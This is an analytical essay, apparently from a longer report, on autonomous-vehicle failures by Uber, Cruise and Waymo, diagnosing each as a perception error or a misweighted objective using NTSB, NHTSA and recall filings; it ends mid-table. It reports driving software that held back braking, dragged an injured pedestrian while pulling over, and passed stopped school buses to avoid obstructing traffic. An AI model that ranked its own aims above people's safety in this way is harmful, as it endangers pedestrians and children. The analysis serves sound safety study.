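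For a given quality of perception, fewer false alarms usually mean more missed hazards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software flags 1,000 emergencies, of which 5 are real. If the car always brakes immediately, it makes 995 needless stops. If it waits a second, 990 of the false alarms clear up, but the delay turns 3 of the real emergencies into collisions. Waiting is worthwhile only if a collision is less than 330 times as bad as a needless stop. No sensible designer would make that trade if a collision could kill someone.

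If an attentive operator prevents nine out of ten of those collisions, waiting leads to 0.3 collisions instead of 3, and it is worthwhile as long as a collision is less than 3,300 times as bad as a needless stop. Uber's rules made much more sense if someone was watching the road.

Some press reports suggest that concern for passenger comfort also contributed to the crash. CityLab (2018) described an internal Uber measure of how far its cars travelled between "bad experiences", such as braking too hard or startling passengers. In early March 2017, the average on Tempe roads was 2 miles. Two anonymous Uber sources cited by Streetsblog (2018) claimed that the company had tuned its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. Seven current and former employees spoke to Business Insider, which reported allegations that senior managers wanted to give Uber's new chief executive,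 Dara Khosrowshahi, a pleasant demonstration ride. The NTSB did not adopt any of these explanations, which remain allegations.

Volvo's emergency braking was off for a different reason. Fortune (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings, linked its deactivation to Uber's wish to reduce "erratic behavior". The NTSB's final report instead says it was off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Both companies confirmed these reasons. Accounts that say only that Uber "disabled emergency braking" conflate the two decisions.

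### Whether the trade-off was part of the objective

The corrected-belief test indicates a wrong objective only if the car could have done the right thing. One could argue that this car couldn't, because its software did not let it brake hard enough. On that view, the software's braking limits were like worn brake pads, and the whole crash was a capability failure.

But the brakes worked, and Uber could change the limits by changing numbers. After the crash, it raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By Shah and colleagues' standard of quick tuning, the car was therefore capable of braking harder. The limits are better understood as choices about which outcomes to prefer. Like the weights in a planner's cost function, they determined whether the car would risk a needless stop or a collision, given the same belief about the road. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which discusses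 the crash, similarly treats a system's attitude to risk as part of its alignment.

The one-second delay is the most debatable part, because it was a way of coping with unreliable perception. Waiting for more evidence is often sensible, and the NTSB accepted that it "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". A one-second wait does little harm when a hazard is five seconds away, but here it used up five-sixths of the remaining time. A planner that weighed the value of more evidence against the distance lost by waiting would not have waited a fixed second in every emergency.

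The software did not brake hard once a collision had become unavoidable. Doubt can't explain this, because the software had already spent its second checking and the hazard was still there. Holding back makes sense only if a slower impact is no better than a faster one, or if someone else will brake. Hard braking would have made little difference to Herzberg, since full braking in the last 0.2 seconds would have reduced the speed by about 4 mph at most. But holding back shows that the software assigned no separate value to making a collision less severe.

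The trade-off between smoothness and caution was therefore part of the car's design objective. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* points out that every driver has to make this compromise, but Uber gave smoothness too much weight. Uber's engineers wrote the rules and the car followed them, so this was a misspecified objective rather than goal misgeneralisation. The failure of prediction still comes first in the explanation, because a correct prediction would have made the braking rules irrelevant.

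The repair test gives the same mixed result. Uber changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its label changes. Both changes improved the software's model of its surroundings. Uber also shortened and later removed the delay, and allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact. These were changes of priority, although better perception may have made them practical. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe.

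### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

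The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras that could have revealed her phone use, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and the company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

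Uber had assigned emergency braking to a person, which a diagnosis of the software alone leaves out. The design depended on her but gave her no warning when the emergency began. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, she also believed that an automatic braking system was running. If so, she was relying on the car to do the emergency braking that Uber had assigned to her.

The NTSB's explanation by law does not assign fault, and legal responsibility was decided separately. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, note that Uber settled a civil case with Herzberg's family and that prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable.

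Uber's priorities also mattered. In autumn 2017, it went from two operators per car to one, and told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as Cruise, used two. With a second operator in the car, the same software might have made the same mistakes that night without killing anyone. Rerunning the software with corrected beliefs could not reveal the decision to use one operator, because managers made that decision and it is not in the code.

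## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along the road because of a rule about what to do after an impact. The car had already stopped before it moved off again, so a bystander could have thought it was prioritizing clearing the lane over the safety of the person underneath. Most of the evidence points to an error in locating her, but the rule also made it too easy for the car to drive away.

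The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published the analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator, as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had relied on a video instead of telling regulators about the dragging, and California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, described Exponent as known for working with defendants and noted that the published analysis is heavily redacted. However, Exponent worked from the car's recordings, and several of its findings are unflattering to Cruise.

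### Two impacts and a second movement

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off from a traffic light on Market Street, with the Nissan in the lane to the left. A woman was crossing Fifth Street ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for almost two seconds, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

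| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again |
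| +5.8 | Its software detects a wheel problem and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest |

These figures are consistent with each other. The first stop lasted only about 0.05 seconds. The car reached 7.7 mph during its second movement but averaged 2 mph, covering 20 feet in 7 seconds, so it must have crept for most of that time. The 20 feet leaves out the distance the car covered between hitting her and first stopping, which was roughly another 24 feet if it braked evenly. This may be why a contractor at the scene found blood two to three car lengths from where the car came to rest, while a Cruise engineer estimated from the car's data that it had moved one or two.

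Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that the robotaxi could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It therefore had more than 2 seconds after the Nissan's collision to start braking. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid hitting her.

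The software had predicted conflicting paths for the woman and the Nissan, but it planned the robotaxi's path without considering that the two might collide. Like Cruise's bus collision in March, this was a capability failure. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But an alert driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without checking. The woman survived with severe injuries.

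### The rule for leaving the lane

After a collision, Cruise's software had to either keep the car where it was or move it out of the way. In both cases, the aim was to reach a minimal risk condition, the state a driverless car falls back on when it can't safely continue its trip. California's regulations define this as a low-risk operating condition, and the definition doesn't specify where the car should be. On Cruise's scale of malfunctions, a car that could still drive fairly well would pull over at the side of the road, while one that had lost its main driving function would stop quickly in its lane.

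Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the software chose what to do after a collision, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases, the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would remain stationary. According to Exponent, the software graded severity by the likelihood of injury. On this occasion, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, while a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane nearest the edge of the road.

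Clearing the lane makes sense because a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard to whoever comes up behind it. Tandon and colleagues (2026), drawing on municipal and public records, also describe how driverless cars that stop when uncertain can obstruct traffic and interfere with emergency crews. But pulling over has risks too, and a Waymo car later hit a utility pole while doing so.

Cruise's software inferred the location of an impact from where it had been tracking objects just beforehand. The woman was lying close to the front of the car, mostly out of view of its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

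From then on, the car did more or less what Cruise had designed it to do. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car set off again under control, and its traction control reacted when the woman's body resisted the movement. By 5.8 seconds after the impact, the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from that of the other wheels that the software diagnosed a malfunction and stopped the car. Cruise had designed this response for mechanical problems, and it did not depend on detecting a person.

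The car therefore never finished pulling over. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car stopped when it did, because it would otherwise have looked for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block. A car that coped better with a dragging wheel would have dragged the pedestrian farther. Mikulik's point that extra competence can make things worse evidently applies when a system has a false belief as well as when it has a wrong objective.

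### Correcting the car's beliefs one at a time

When the car first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, as the rule required. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software concluded that the car still had to move. Exponent called the false side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor.

Correcting these beliefs separately shows which of them mattered:

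| Corrected belief, with the others unchanged | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The impact was at the front | The car makes an emergency stop and stays put |
| The car is already in the outermost lane | The car stays put |
| The object it hit was a pedestrian | The car pulls over |
| A person is under the car | Unclear |

If the software had located the woman correctly, it would have recorded a frontal impact and the car would have stayed where it was. The car was able to do this, since it had already stopped. The dragging was therefore a capability failure under the corrected-belief test. This classification is more certain than the one for Waymo's towed pickup, because Exponent identified both the alternative response and the belief that would have triggered it.

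The second row is less reassuring than it looks. With a correct map, the car would probably not have dragged the woman, even without any information about her, but only because it had no better place to stop. If the same side impact had happened one lane further from the kerb, the car would have started moving again.

The third row is surprising because recognising the woman consistently would not have prevented the dragging. The software identified her correctly before the Nissan hit her, but only intermittently as she tumbled. Cruise's collision rule divided objects into two groups, one for vehicles and other large objects and one for vulnerable road users. It put small and unidentified objects in the second group, so it already treated whatever the car had hit as a possible person.

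The last row would matter if, for example, a cyclist fell against the side of a car and slid under it behind the front wheel. "Side impact" would be true, but a rule that depended only on the impact could still send the car forward. The factors that Cruise's recall filing lists as determining the response don't include what is under the car. But Exponent wrote that the software's failure to locate the woman while she was underneath contributed to the movement, so if the software had located her, some other part of the system might have kept the car still. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

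### Whether the rule was also at fault

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) summarises Quinn Emanuel's explanation that the dragging happened because a manoeuvre designed to improve safety went wrong when the car did not detect the pedestrian underneath. On this view, the rule was sound, but the car applied it at the wrong moment because its information was wrong. The rule's design supports this view. It took the likelihood of injury into account and called for an emergency stop when the software recognised a frontal collision, so in a clear case Cruise had already put the injured person ahead of the flow of traffic. Cruise's staff seem to have had the same priority. According to several people at a meeting with NHTSA the next day, Cruise's director of systems integrity agreed that moving was the last thing one would want to do with a pedestrian underneath.

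One could go further and say that the car's goal was always to reach the minimal risk condition, and that pulling over was only a means to it. On this reading, the software was wrong about which state carried the least risk. This argument is more convincing than the similar defence of the Waymo car that disobeyed a police officer, because Cruise's software estimated the likelihood of injury separately from choosing a manoeuvre.

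The rule can be criticized for making the car drive off when its data gave reason for doubt. The software had tracked the object it hit only intermittently and treated it as a possible person, and the car's left front wheel had just run over something. The software still based the decision on one uncertain label. The corrected-belief test can't detect this fault, because correcting the label also removes the uncertainty that the rule handled badly. Exponent's alert human driver would not have known where the woman was either, but would have stayed put for that reason.

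*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* makes both criticisms. It says the software failed to retain the fact that the car had just run over a presumed pedestrian, which would be a capability failure. It also suggests that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring confirmation from remote staff before a car that had hit a pedestrian moved again. This change to the rules would have worked even if the software had made the same error.

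Cruise had remote assistance agents in Arizona who advised its driverless cars but did not steer them. Fortune (2024) reported that a three-second video of the incident reached them within seconds, but that by then the car had already recorded a side collision and begun to pull over. Notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning attribute the label "minor collision" to the remote staff. But Exponent traced the decision to the car's software, and the car moved off less than two seconds after the impact, too soon for the remote staff to have made that decision.

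Whether waiting would have been worth the obstruction depends on how often the cars would have had to wait. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suppose that dragging someone is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for half a minute while an agent checks the video (the figure is invented). Even at the lowest estimated rate, one dragging in 100 million miles, waiting would be worthwhile unless the cars touched something other than a vehicle more than once every 1,000 miles, and a robotaxi that hit things that often should not be on the road.

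This calculation allows for the traffic cones and fallen branches that the software would also have treated as possible people. It doesn't allow for a stopped car blocking an ambulance, which could do far more harm than a half-minute delay. But an agent who saw an ambulance behind the car could tell it to move once the video showed that nobody was underneath. The rule therefore looks wrong for uncertain cases, although its ranking was right when the software's information was correct.

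The dragging is therefore similar to the third row of the braking example in the first section, where the car had both a bad estimate and a bad weighting, and correcting either would have prevented the crash. The false belief is the better-documented cause. If the default was also wrong, it was a priority error. That would make it a misspecified objective, because Cruise had set out the criteria for these responses, and the reasons for them, in documents that Exponent reviewed. Nothing suggests that the preference for clearing the lane came from training, as goal misgeneralisation would require.

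### A remedy that fits either explanation

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update therefore changed the car's behaviour after this kind of collision, but the repair test also requires knowing how the update produced that change.

The filing describes the remedy only as an update to the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which both detected collisions and selected the response. Cruise could have improved the subsystem's estimate of where an impact occurred, made the car stay still after more kinds of impact, or done both. The filing describes the defect as a pullover that was "not the desired post-collision response", which sounds like a fault in the rule for selecting a response. But it attributes the pullover on 2 October to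 the car wrongly classifying the collision as a side impact, and it lists the cause of the defect as "not reported".

On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's engineers discussed a quick fix to help its cars detect pedestrians underneath them or farther out. This would have improved only the cars' perception. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against grounding the fleet while the engineers developed the fix. Quinn Emanuel's report does not establish whether it became the recall remedy a month later.

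The regulator's documents don't separate the two kinds of change either. In a request for information, NHTSA defined a "collision response incident" as one in which the software both failed to keep detecting and correctly classifying a road user or object and failed to respond appropriately. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, describes the recall as addressing the car's behaviour after a collision and repeats Cruise's statement that the updated car would have stayed still. By then, Cruise had stopped operating, and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

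The section of Exponent's analysis on Cruise's collision rules contains three tables, but the published version redacts even their titles. If the tables list the car's response to each type of impact, comparing them with the updated versions would show whether Cruise changed the rule. Simulating the updated car hitting a person who really was at its side could also show this. The car would still pull over if Cruise had only made the software better at locating impacts.

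## Hazards detected but underrated: a utility pole and a flooded road

Cruise's software lost track of where the injured woman was, but in two Waymo failures the software apparently detected a hazard ahead and the car went on anyway. One car hit a utility pole in Phoenix in 2024, and another drove into floodwater in San Antonio in 2026. Both cars were empty, and no one was injured. These failures look more like faults in the objective than the bus and pickup collisions did, but Waymo's filings don't rule out that the software also got facts wrong.

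### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- the pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface;
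- the perception system "assigned a low damage score" to it;
- it was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

The last condition implies that the car would not react to the pole itself. If a rubbish bin had stood beside the pole, the car might have steered around the bin and so missed the pole by luck.

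That is odd even for an object with a low score. The low damage cost $D$ mattered in the first section's braking example because braking also had a cost. But a car pulling over in an alley can usually stop a few metres further on at almost no extra cost, so even a small penalty for hitting the pole should have been enough to make it pick another spot. Human drivers steer around empty cardboard boxes for the same reason. The software therefore probably ignored any object whose score was below some threshold.

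Like Uber's one-second delay, a filter of this kind would reduce needless braking. But it also means the design may have had two faults. The software scored the pole too low, which is the only fault Waymo mentions, and it may also have ignored low-scoring objects even when avoiding them had no downside.

One critic of the recall asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have survived peer review, simulation and road testing. The first condition suggests that the score rarely mattered, because most poles stand behind a kerb, where a mapped road edge keeps cars away from them whatever their scores. The affected software dated from March 2022, so Waymo's cars had presumably passed poles every day for two years without hitting them. As in CoinRun, this good record didn't show that the system was responding to the right thing.

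### Whether the score was a belief or a value

Waymo does not define "damage score" in the filing. The name suggests an estimate of how bad contact with an object would be, which belongs with $D$ rather than with the probability $p$, but the score came from the perception system. This is practical because perception has the most detailed data on an object's size, shape and surface, and can best distinguish a bag from a rock. But the planner then receives a judgement about consequences in the same form as a measurement of width.

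The score could have been too low for several reasons, and they call for different diagnoses:

| Why the score was low | If the software identified the pole correctly | If it also predicted the impact correctly |
|---|---|---|
| It mistook the pole for something soft, such as a bush | avoids the pole | avoids the pole |
| It identified the pole but expected it to give way | hits the pole | avoids the pole |
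| It identified the pole and foresaw the damage, but the score gave that damage too little weight | hits the pole | hits the pole |

The first two rows are capability failures, and the last is a fault in the objective. As with the police officer's order, the corrected-belief test can distinguish them only if it corrects the car's beliefs about the facts and leaves the score unchanged.

The critic, who was partly speculating, thought that the software had correctly identified the pole but that a stored value marked utility poles as acceptable to hit. The wrong value would then have applied to every utility pole. If an engineer had entered it as a ranking of what matters, it would be a misspecified objective.

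Waymo's filing doesn't confirm this, because it never states how the software classified the pole. Its wording also counts slightly against a single value for all poles. If every pole had a low score, Waymo would not have needed to list the low score as a separate condition. Some poles presumably scored higher, as they would if perception worked out each score from the object's appearance. (The filing also covers "pole-like" objects, though, so the condition may only separate some types of object from others.)

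A score based on appearance would probably come from a trained network. The network might have learned that thin upright objects do little damage because many of those it encountered in the roadway were flexible plastic posts. That would be a bad generalisation, but calling it goal misgeneralisation is a stretch, since the network would have made a wrong prediction about poles and the car would not have been pursuing some other goal by hitting them.

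A better way to tell whether the score was a belief or a value is to ask what evidence could prove it wrong. A forecast of dents and repair bills is a belief because an engineer can check it against a damaged car, whereas how much the dents matter is a value because no inspection could settle it. The collision caused some damage, so if the score was a forecast, it was probably wrong. Any threshold below which the car ignored an object was a choice about how much damage to disregard. The most likely diagnosis is therefore a factual error that led to a collision because of a questionable priority.

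The remedy doesn't reveal much more. Between 29 May and 3 June, Waymo installed software "to improve the ADS response to pole or pole-like permanent objects". The update could have improved recognition of poles, raised their score or lowered the threshold. Waymo also added hard road edges to its map between such objects and the driveable surface, and all its cars were using the new map by 6 June. These edges would keep a car away from a pole whichever of the table's three rows was true, so adding them isn't evidence for any one row.

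The critic called the map change a workaround, because the alley was driveable apart from the poles and the map contained no error. But Waymo wrote that the changes would ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the map had not met the company's own standard. Both could be right, since a map can show the driveable surface accurately and still lack an edge that the specifications require. Waymo listed the cause of the defect as "not reported".

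### Gates and chains

Eight days before the pole collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo that covered collisions with stationary objects such as gates and chains. Waymo later recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because of these collisions, as documented in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). NHTSA had cited seven of them, and Waymo reported nine more. All 16 happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused an injury.

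Waymo attributed the collisions to the way the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". This explanation allows for either a wrong belief or a wrong response, and the cause may have differed between collisions. A chain across a driveway is thin enough for sensors to miss. A car that hits a gate is more likely to have detected the gate but misjudged it, perhaps by expecting it to open.

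The remedy was again a software update, which Waymo released on 7 November 2024 and had installed across its fleet by 26 December. Waymo had been working on the problem with gates and chains since before NHTSA's investigation began in May, so the work took more than seven months, compared with just over two weeks for the pole. Waymo could probably have corrected a single wrong value much sooner, but the difference might also reflect the variety of barriers the software had to handle. The pole case is more informative because Waymo named the quantity that was too low.

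### Floodwater on a fast road

The San Antonio car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026, a day when 4.42 inches of rain fell at the city's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). The car detected "potentially untraversable" water and slowed down but kept going, and the current swept it away.

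Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. It describes a defect in which a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop in response to detecting" floodwater. The regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), doesn't mention detection. It describes software that may let a car slow and then drive into standing water, which could also be true of a car that slowed for the rain and never noticed the flood. Press reports mostly repeated the regulator's version. Waymo's wording is much more useful here because it rules out the simplest capability failure, in which the car misses the water.

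At least three explanations remain. The software may have underestimated the depth of the water, put too low a cost on entering it, or put too high a cost on stopping in a fast lane. A small extension of the braking example shows how they fit together. Let $q$ be the software's estimate of the chance that the water is impassable, $W$ the penalty for driving into impassable water, and $S$ the penalty for stopping. The car stops only if

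$$qW > S$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $q$ is 0.2, $W$ is 20 and $S$ is 5. The expected penalty for going on is 4, which is less than $S$, so the car goes on. It would stop if $q$ rose to 0.3, if $W$ rose to 30, or if $S$ fell to 3. Any of these changes would have prevented the accident, so we can't tell from the accident alone which number was wrong. $W$ and $S$ are particularly hard to separate because only their ratio affects the decision, so doubling both wouldn't change the car's behaviour.

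Cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of muddy water, not the road underneath, so the software has to infer the depth. Slowing down is the right response to a shallow flood because it helps the tyres keep their grip, so software that judged the water to be probably shallow would have slowed the car, as happened here. Higher speeds make depth harder to infer because the car needs more distance to stop. With gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 53 metres from 40 mph but only 21 metres from 25 mph, so on the faster road the software has to judge the water from more than twice as far away. However, this car had already slowed down, so it could presumably still have stopped at the edge once it had a closer view.

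A planner might account for the delay and minor damage from entering water but not the chance of losing control. Waymo identified loss of control as the safety risk but did not say whether the software had accounted for it.

**The penalty for stopping.** This explanation best fits the recall's restriction to faster roads. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026), also called the problem "specific to higher-speed roadways". Stopping on those roads is dangerous. A driver coming up behind at 40 mph would have approached the car at 25 mph if it had slowed to 15 mph, and at 40 mph if it had stopped. If the software does stop for the same water on slower streets, it gives enough weight to staying out of a flood, and the difference on faster roads is a higher penalty for stopping. That would be a priority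 error. But Waymo may also have limited the recall to faster roads because entering water is more dangerous there, even if its cars behave the same way on slower ones.

The filing is therefore evidence of a fault in what the car did after detecting the water, and weaker evidence that the penalty for stopping was too high. It doesn't rule out a poor estimate of depth, because "potentially" could mean a 5% or a 95% chance that the road was impassable. At 95%, driving on would be hard to defend with any sensible penalties, while at 5% the estimate itself would be the most likely fault. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank and gave no figure for the chance. Without that figure, the corrected-belief test has no clear result, since nobody outside the company can tell whether the car would have stopped if it had been certain that the road was impassable.

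### Repairs that keep cars away from water

On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on fast roads. Because this interim remedy worked by keeping cars from reaching the water, it didn't have to improve the software's estimate of depth or change how it weighs outcomes. The repair test is therefore inconclusive. By contrast, the remedy in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on closed freeway lanes, explicitly includes a change in what the software prioritises.

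The restrictions also depended on knowing where water would be. In May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before forecasters had issued a flash flood advisory. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how a robotaxi carrying Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over into a flooded church car park. Then it drove into a flooded road "at normal speed". The third time, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, although the left-hand lane had less water and other cars were using it easily.

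Knudsen's account makes poor perception a more plausible explanation for San Antonio as well. A car that enters water without slowing has probably not recognised it as a hazard, and a car that could compare depths should have chosen the left-hand lane. Both mistakes can be explained without assuming that the car put too much weight on avoiding stops. But this is one passenger's description of different roads, and the San Antonio car did slow down, so the two cars may have failed for different reasons. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

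Waymo suspended service in six cities that month, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It reopened to passengers in San Antonio in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that updated software could better detect floodwater and adjust the car's navigation, and that the company's alerts now responded faster to changing weather. Better detection improves capability. The navigation change is ambiguous, since it could mean finding a way around water or giving more weight to avoiding it.

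It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy for the recall. In May, NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. News coverage of the return to service doesn't mention such a report. It describes the new software too briefly to show whether any cost or threshold changed.

The cars' later behaviour could be better evidence of what Waymo changed than the descriptions of the update. The cars should enter deep water less often whether Waymo improved the estimate of depth or only raised the penalty for entering water. But they should also stop less often for shallow water if the estimate improved, and make more needless stops if only the penalty rose.

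Some stops have looked needless. In early May, after the interim restrictions but months before the new software, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for water on the road and blocked a lane. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). This is some evidence that the software could already prioritize avoiding water over keeping traffic moving, at least on a city street.

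On 18 November, after the update, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, and the mayor counted at least five stranded Waymo cars. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one that stopped in the lane with the least water, blocking everyone else. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) called the cars "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. The difference matters because a car that refuses to enter shallow water is too cautious or has overestimated the depth, while one that has stalled in deep water has repeated the San Antonio mistake. The storm was also a severe test, since it gave downtown San Francisco more rain than on any other 18 November since 1918. Nobody has published a count of the cars that crossed shallow water correctly or turned back from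 deep water, which we would need for a comparison with April.

Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during that storm and, after reopening, suspended it again on 23 November before the next one arrived. The company wrote that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads", in a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Seven months after the San Antonio accident, Waymo still relied partly on people to decide when to keep its cars away from floodwater.

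## Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's report on school buses is much more specific than its report on the San Antonio flood, which left several possible faults open. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove past them to avoid being in the way. Waymo described this as one aim overriding another, and wrote that its fix changed which aim took priority. The case is therefore a leading candidate for pursuit of a wrong objective, although a false prediction triggered the behavior. Cars kept passing stopped buses after the fix, at least one of them because a person had given it wrong information.

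### A feature for getting out of the way

Drivers in every American state have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from its side.

Recall report 25E084 covers 3,067 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. In it, Waymo explained that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This is usually sensible, since a car blocking a bus in a narrow street ought to move. Near a stopped school bus, it led to the following sequence:

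1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. While the car was yielding, the software judged that it might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software "reasoned that it should proceed" in order to get out of that vehicle's way.
4. The car moved off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

The second step was new. Waymo said the feature existed earlier, but the behaviour appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo did not describe the false predictions, but presumably the software sometimes predicted that a loading bus would pull away, and so treated the waiting car as an obstruction. Waymo also did not specify whether the decision came from a written rule or a trained network, although the word "reasoned" suggests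 deliberation.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. On 30 October, a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

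A media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street towards the right side of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. This incident and Waymo's first known event both happened on 22 September, but they may be separate incidents, because the car in Waymo's event only slowed to 5 mph.

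### The tests disagree

The corrected-belief test points to a capability failure. A bus that is still loading children is not about to leave, so a car waiting for it is not holding it up. If the software had predicted this correctly, there would have been no reason for the feature to move the car. The car was clearly able to stay where it was, at least when it had already stopped.

The repair test supports the opposite conclusion. According to Waymo, the updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of other vehicles' way over "appropriately remaining stationary" when a school bus has its signals on. This changes the ranking of two aims, and it would work even if the software kept making the same false prediction. Waymo also referred to priorities in its 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes.

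This evidence is limited because the update also contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe, and one of them may have corrected the prediction. Waymo also wrote its account after the event. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Tanya Topka (2025), NHTSA's director of defects investigation, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall. Waymo had finished installing the fix a week earlier, and its safety board decided on the recall on 2 December. Still, the wording is probably accurate, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its car's priorities when it could have blamed a prediction.

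A variation on the braking example shows how both tests can be right. Let $b$ be the software's estimate of the chance that the car is holding up a priority vehicle, $I$ the penalty for doing so, and $L$ the penalty for passing a school bus with its signals on. The car moves off if

$$bI > L$$

In the table, all the figures are invented and $I$ is always 10.

| Situation | $b$ | $L$ | Cost of staying ($bI$) | Action |
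|---|---|---|---|---|
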